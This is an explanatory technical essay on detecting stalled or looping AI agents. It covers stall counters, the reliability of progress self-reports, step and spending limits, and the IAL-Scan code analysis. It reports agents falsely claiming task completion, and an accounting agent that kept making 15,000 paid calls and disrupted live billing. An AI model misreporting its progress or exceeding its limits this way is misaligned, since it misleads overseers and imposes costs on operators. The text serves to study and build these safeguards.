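Asking a model to score stagnation doesn't solve the problem if new directions get the best scores. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 scores each turn from 0.0 to 1.0, where 0.0 is the best score and means a completely new direction. The 40 analyses could therefore all score 0.0. The scale suits that study's definition of stagnation, repeating strategies that have already failed, but it would miss this kind of stall.

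Counting passing tests also doesn't distinguish the two runs at first, since neither agent repairs anything in its first 40 steps. A 50-step window distinguishes them only because the correct edit comes before the window ends, and the stalled agent still wastes 50 steps before it is flagged. A program might distinguish them sooner by counting the files the agent has opened that use the faulty function. That count would rise during a well-directed search and stay flat while the agent only wrote analyses.

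The measure has to come from the task because the same actions can be progress on one task and a stall on another. If the user had asked for 40 analyses, the second run would have finished the task. A detector that reads only the actions and their results must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. The web service had this problem too. Its agents' output met their acceptance rule but was not what the service needed.

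### Magentic-One's stall counter

A model can read the task, so another option is to have one keep a record of progress. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, gave this job to a lead agent, the Orchestrator, in a system from Microsoft Research. It directed four others that browsed the web, read files, wrote code and ran it. Before each assignment, the Orchestrator answered five questions:

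1. Is the task complete?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What should that agent do?

If the team was repeating itself or making no progress, the program added one to a counter. Work continued until the counter exceeded two, which gave the agents time to recover from small errors. The Orchestrator then considered what had gone wrong, recorded what it had learned and revised its plan, and the other agents started again with empty histories.

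The third question is separate from the second, so the counter could rise during the 40 analyses even though no action repeats, but only if the Orchestrator detects that the analyses are useless. The Orchestrator could also mistake the 40 file reads for a lack of progress and restart a search that was working. The agents would then lose the contents of the files, except for any facts the Orchestrator had recorded.

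The published tests don't isolate the counter's effect. Performance on a set of research questions fell by 31% when Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler one, but the simpler version also lacked planning and detailed instructions to the other agents. In GPT-4o's analysis of the system's logs, the most common problem was still that agents persisted with unproductive actions, such as repeating a failed web search, so the counter did not prevent all the stalls it was designed to catch.

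The design is still in use, and *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (Microsoft, 2026) announced a stable version in July 2026. The current version counts consecutive rounds without progress and restarts the team with a new plan when the count exceeds a maximum. Microsoft's example allows three such rounds, two restarts and ten rounds in total. A team that never made progress would start over after rounds 4 and 8, then reach the overall limit. Microsoft warns that nobody has tested how well this works outside the original Magentic-One design.

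### How well models report their own progress

A stall counter's reliability depends on the answers it counts. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) has a model label an agent as stuck if it "failed to make meaningful progress for several steps", so the model must decide what counts as meaningful. The answer template for an agent that isn't stuck also includes a summary stating that the agent completed the task successfully, but an agent can avoid getting stuck and still give a wrong answer.

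*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) measured how accurately models report the stage of their own work. The agents handled simulated customer requests and ended each message with one of four labels: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or complete. A program determined the correct label from the state of the environment and accepted either of the first two if the agent had not yet changed anything.

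| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra count labels that the program could read only after the researchers removed some extra formatting. For the models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong mid-task labels named a stage the agent had already left. GPT-6 Astra's errors at the end of a task also named an earlier stage.

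Errors in reporting an agent's stage also matter for judging whether it is stalled, though the two tasks differ. A program that relied on GPT-5.5's labels could treat a working agent as not started, and one that relied on GPT-6 Astra's could keep a finished agent working. The answers also depend on the situation. When Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was still unfinished.

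They recommend checking a model's report against an independent record of the task wherever one exists. *Loop Engineering* (2026) similarly calls for stopping conditions that a machine can check and for verification that doesn't depend on the agents that did the work.

### The case for simple rules

Many tasks have no good progress measure, and building one takes work. Counting identical calls takes a few lines of code and no knowledge of the task, so a developer can use the same rule for every agent from the first day. *Same Model, Different Harness* also cites predictability as an advantage. Its detector checks facts already in the run's record, such as the same command failing in the same way, and always makes the same decision for the same pattern, without a model call. A developer can therefore reproduce a flag and see exactly what caused it, which is much harder when a model makes the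 decision.

A poor definition of progress can also do harm. In Park and Choi's experiment, removing a verification step raised the simulated sign-ups, so the change passed the outside check. The judge rejected one such change because it would let in people with unverified addresses. On a real website the judge might well have been right, but the table above counts the rejection as a mistake. The outside check would also fail useful work that doesn't raise sign-ups at once, such as tidying the code. A rule that only counts repeated calls can't push an agent towards the wrong goal in this way.

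A repeat rule is worth keeping even when a task measure is available, because it takes almost no computation and can stop an obvious loop after a few steps, whereas a plateau rule must wait for its full window. But the absence of a flag is weak evidence of progress, as the six weeks of approved cycles show. If an agent never repeats itself and its task has no outside measure, a limit on steps or spending may be the only automatic stop left.

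## Limits on steps and spending, and code that lacks them

An accounting agent at a financial-services company ran up a cloud bill of about $50,000 in less than an hour. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Pogorelec (2026) took a headline from it, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The details below come from a retelling by Churchill (2026), *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, whose firm runs agents unattended.

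The agent's job was to reconcile anomalies in a ledger, and it could read and write the company's billing databases directly. It found a corrupted null (a marker for a missing value), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. With no attacker involved, the agent kept trying to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid calls and disrupting live transactions.

Churchill blames the lack of a spending ceiling, but does not say whether the agent had some other limit that failed to stop it, which services charged for the calls, or whether the calls were identical. If they were identical, Gemini CLI's rule would have flagged the fifth, after about $17 of spending. If the agent tried a different correction each time, a rule that looks for exact repeats would have flagged none of the 15,000.

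A cap on calls would have worked either way. The average call cost about $50,000 / 15,000 = $3.33, so a cap of 100 calls would have limited the bill to about $333. That figure is a rough estimate, because early calls may have been cheaper if the agent's history grew. At 250 calls a minute or more, the agent would have reached the cap within 24 seconds.

The pace also affects what a limit should count. An agent that waited for each result would have had to complete four calls every second, which is very fast for calls this expensive, so many of them probably ran at the same time. If so, a cap on turns might have allowed far more than 100 calls, since one turn can contain several.

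Even 100 calls can do damage if they write to a billing database, so Churchill also recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check would apply.

### What the limits count

Most agent frameworks, the code libraries used to build agents, offer some limit of this kind. OpenAI's *Running agents* states that the company's Agents SDK raises an error if a run exceeds a maximum number of turns. The default is ten, according to Tessl's copy of the documentation.

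In LangGraph, another framework, developers lay out an agent as a graph. Each node is a piece of work, such as a model call, and the connections determine what runs next. LangGraph's "recursion limit" caps the number of steps taken through this graph. According to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*, the program raises an error when the steps run out, which prevents infinite loops.

Limits on steps don't control how long a step takes or what it costs, so developers can also limit time and money. freeCodeCamp's *How to build a production safe agent loop* mentions two more cases that show why the choice of limit matters. Both are brief anecdotes, so their figures are less certain. The last two columns of the table assume that each agent spent money at a constant rate.

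| Case | Duration | Bill | Bill with a one-hour limit | Time to reach a $100 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | under 1 hour | about $50,000 | about $50,000 | 7 seconds or less |
| Claude Code, July 2025 | 5 hours | $16,000–50,000 | $3,200–10,000 | 36 seconds to 2 minutes |
| Four LangChain agents | 11 days | $47,000 | about $180 | about 34 minutes |

A one-hour limit would have saved nearly all the money in the eleven-day case but none in the accounting case. Checking the bill daily would also have caught the eleven-day case, after about $4,300 in spending. Only the spending limit works at all three rates of spending.

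Churchill distinguishes a limit from a dashboard or an alert, which reports money that the agent has already spent. The program should check the limit before each paid action and refuse the action if it would exceed the budget. This is difficult because the price of a model call depends on the length of a response that the model hasn't written yet. The total may also leave out calls in progress. If 50 calls at $3.33 each are under way when the total reaches the limit, the agent exceeds it by about $167. To prevent this, the program can set aside the highest possible price of each call before it starts and return the unspent part to the budget afterwards.

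### A limit on the wrong path

An agent can keep repeating itself without exceeding its turn limit if the limit applies only to each attempt. Suppose a program gives an agent ten turns to repair a ledger entry, checks the entry, and starts the agent again if the check fails. Nothing limits the number of attempts, so the agent can use 15,000 turns over 1,500 attempts.

A turn limit in OpenAI's SDK leaves this gap if the developer adds such a retry. OpenAI's developer guide, also called *Running agents*, describes one run as one turn of the application, so an application that starts a new run also starts a new count.

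Limits at several levels multiply, so agents can make many calls even when no single agent's limit looks dangerous. *ASI08 cascading failures*, a security guide, gives the example of three agents that call one another. When a tool fails, the first agent tries three times, each of those tries leads the second agent to try three times, and each of those leads the third to try three times, for a total of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. If each agent makes three retries on top of its original attempt, the total is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

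Some retries don't count toward an agent's turn limit. Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* describes a service that runs agents for long periods and automatically retries their failed model calls, so one turn can include several attempts at the same call.

The remedy is to put the limit at a point that every repeated path goes through. In the ledger example, the program could limit all attempts to a combined 30 turns, or start the ten-turn agent at most three times.

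### Searching the code before the agent runs

Developers can look for missing limits in an agent's code before the agent gets stuck in a loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a program that searches the source code of Python agents for "infinite agentic loops" (IALs). These are paths in the code that can repeat model calls, tool calls or other agent work without an effective limit. Such a path makes an endless run possible, but an agent may use it for years without getting stuck.

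IAL-Scan works in five stages:

1. It translates the code into a common description that doesn't depend on the framework. The description records what controls each repetition, which calls cost money, which data grows, and where the code can stop.
2. It connects these parts in a graph. This includes connections that the framework makes behind the scenes, such as passing a tool's result back to the model.
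3. It finds groups of parts that can lead back to themselves. It keeps a group only if the agent can reach it and if it includes agent work, costly calls or growing data. It discards ordinary repetition, such as reading a list page by page.
4. It checks whether an effective limit covers the whole repeated path. A limit on an inner agent doesn't count if an outer retry can start that agent again.
5. It asks GPT-5.5 to discard doubtful candidates. The model can remove a candidate but can't add one.

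The worked example comes from an open-source project called bisheng. Its code for using models from the company Moonshot amounts to this:

```
repeat while the model's last response ended with a tool call:
    send the history to the model
    for each tool call in the response:
        if it is a web search, add it to the history
        otherwise, leave this inner loop
```

The code always calls the model at least once. If the model's output contains a web search request, the code adds the request to the history and calls the model again, repeating this until an output contains no search request. IAL-Scan doesn't count this exit condition as a limit because it depends on the model's output.

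The last line of the code exits only the inner loop. If the model's only request is for a different tool, the code adds nothing to the history, and the outer loop sends the model the same history again.

The repeated searches also become more expensive, because the model rereads the whole history each time. Suppose the history starts at 1,000 tokens and each search adds 500. Ten model calls then read 32,500 tokens in total, while 100 calls read 2,575,000, about 79 times as many. Some services reduce this cost by charging less for text they have recently processed.

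A detector that monitors the agent's actions might miss this repetition because it happens inside the function that calls the model. From outside that function, it can look like one very slow model call. Another confirmed case, in an NVIDIA customer-service assistant, also repeats before the agent acts. If the model returns an empty response, the code adds a message asking for a real one and tries again, with no limit on retries.

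The repair can be small. In bisheng, a counter that ended the outer loop after ten model calls would cover both kinds of repetition.

### What the 91.9% measures

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 repositories (a repository is a project's collection of code). The search narrowed as follows:

| Stage | Findings | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the code analysis | 340 | 264 |
| Findings left after GPT-5.5's review | 74 | – |
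| Confirmed by people | 68 | 47 |

Retries without a limit accounted for 17 of the confirmed cases, repeated tool calls for 16, and conversations between several agents for 14. Two thirds of the cases were in projects built with LangGraph or AutoGen, where the framework's connections can create a repeated path even when the code has no visible loop.

Of the program's 74 findings, 68 were correct, a precision of 91.9%. Two of the researchers reviewed each finding separately and initially agreed on 94.6% of them. In the six findings they rejected, the path did repeat, but it had a limit that was hard for the program to detect. One agent, for example, relied on its framework's default limit of three iterations.

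This is good evidence that a developer who receives a warning from IAL-Scan should look at the code. It doesn't show that any of the 68 paths has caused a runaway bill, or how likely one is to do so. Hou and colleagues list excessive API costs as an impact in 65 cases, but they infer this from what the code allows, not from actual bills.

Precision also leaves out the cases that IAL-Scan missed. To look for missed cases, the researchers ran two other methods on the 264 projects with candidates. One used a coding agent to examine each project, and the other sent files to a model one at a time. These methods raised alerts at 239 places where IAL-Scan had reported nothing, and manual review confirmed seven of them.

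IAL-Scan found 68 of the 75 known cases, or 91%. The true share could be much lower, because the search for missed cases did not cover the 6,285 projects where the code analysis had found no candidates. In the other 264 projects, a missed case came to light only if another method flagged it. The fault affects at least 47 projects, or 0.7% of the collection, but it could be more common because of these gaps in the search.

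The results of GPT-5.5's review vary somewhat between runs. The code analysis produced the same 340 candidates in all three runs, but the final lists contained 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the list grew to 136 findings but included only 41 of the confirmed cases. A developer who has time to check more false positives could skip the model and read all the candidates.

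Hou and colleagues exclude stalls that cannot be seen in the code. An agent with a firm limit of 50 turns has no fault for IAL-Scan to report, even if it uses all 50 to write useless analyses. Conversely, the code in bisheng lacks a limit, but a run in which the model searches twice and then answers is neither a loop nor a stall. IAL-Scan and a loop detector cannot replace each other, because IAL-Scan checks whether the code limits a run, while a loop detector checks what the agent is doing in a particular run.

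### A fixed limit as a detector

A run can reach its step limit without being stuck in a loop. LangGraph's troubleshooting guide advises developers who did not expect many steps to check for an infinite loop, but notes that a complex graph may reach the default limit naturally. For such a graph, the guide suggests a higher limit and gives 1,000 as an example.

How often the limit is right to stop a run depends on how long healthy runs take. Suppose 10 of 100 runs are stuck and would never end. Of the 90 healthy runs, 60 finish within 20 steps, another 25 within 50, and the last 5 within 100.

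| Limit | Stuck runs stopped | Healthy runs cut off | Share of stopped runs that were stuck | Steps used by stuck runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 10 | 30 | 25% | 200 |
| 50 steps | 10 | 5 | 67% | 500 |
| 100 steps | 10 | 0 | 100% | 1,000 |

Every limit stops all ten stuck runs, whether the agent repeats one call, acts at random or does varied work without progress. No repeat rule can stop all ten. But the limit that lets every healthy run finish allows stuck runs five times as many steps as the strictest limit does. A stricter limit saves steps only by cutting off long runs, including healthy ones.

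The limit also gives no early warning. With a limit of 100, an agent that gets stuck at step 5 continues for another 95 steps. An agent that gets stuck at step 95 continues for only five more, but the developer sees the same error and can't tell from it when the agent got stuck.

Stopping a run that is working properly can lose more than its last few steps. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes runs that reached the turn limit while calling tools. Some of the work seemed complete, but the user could not retrieve the final output or the last tool result. Catching the error and allowing one more round of tool calls produced the same error. A program that saves its results as it goes can pause at the limit and let a person decide whether to raise the limit.

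Adding a repeat rule reduces the number of steps that stuck runs use under a generous limit. Suppose five of the ten stuck runs are simple loops that the rule stops at step 15, and the limit stops the other five at step 100. Together they use 575 steps instead of 1,000. All 90 healthy runs still finish if the rule flags none of them.
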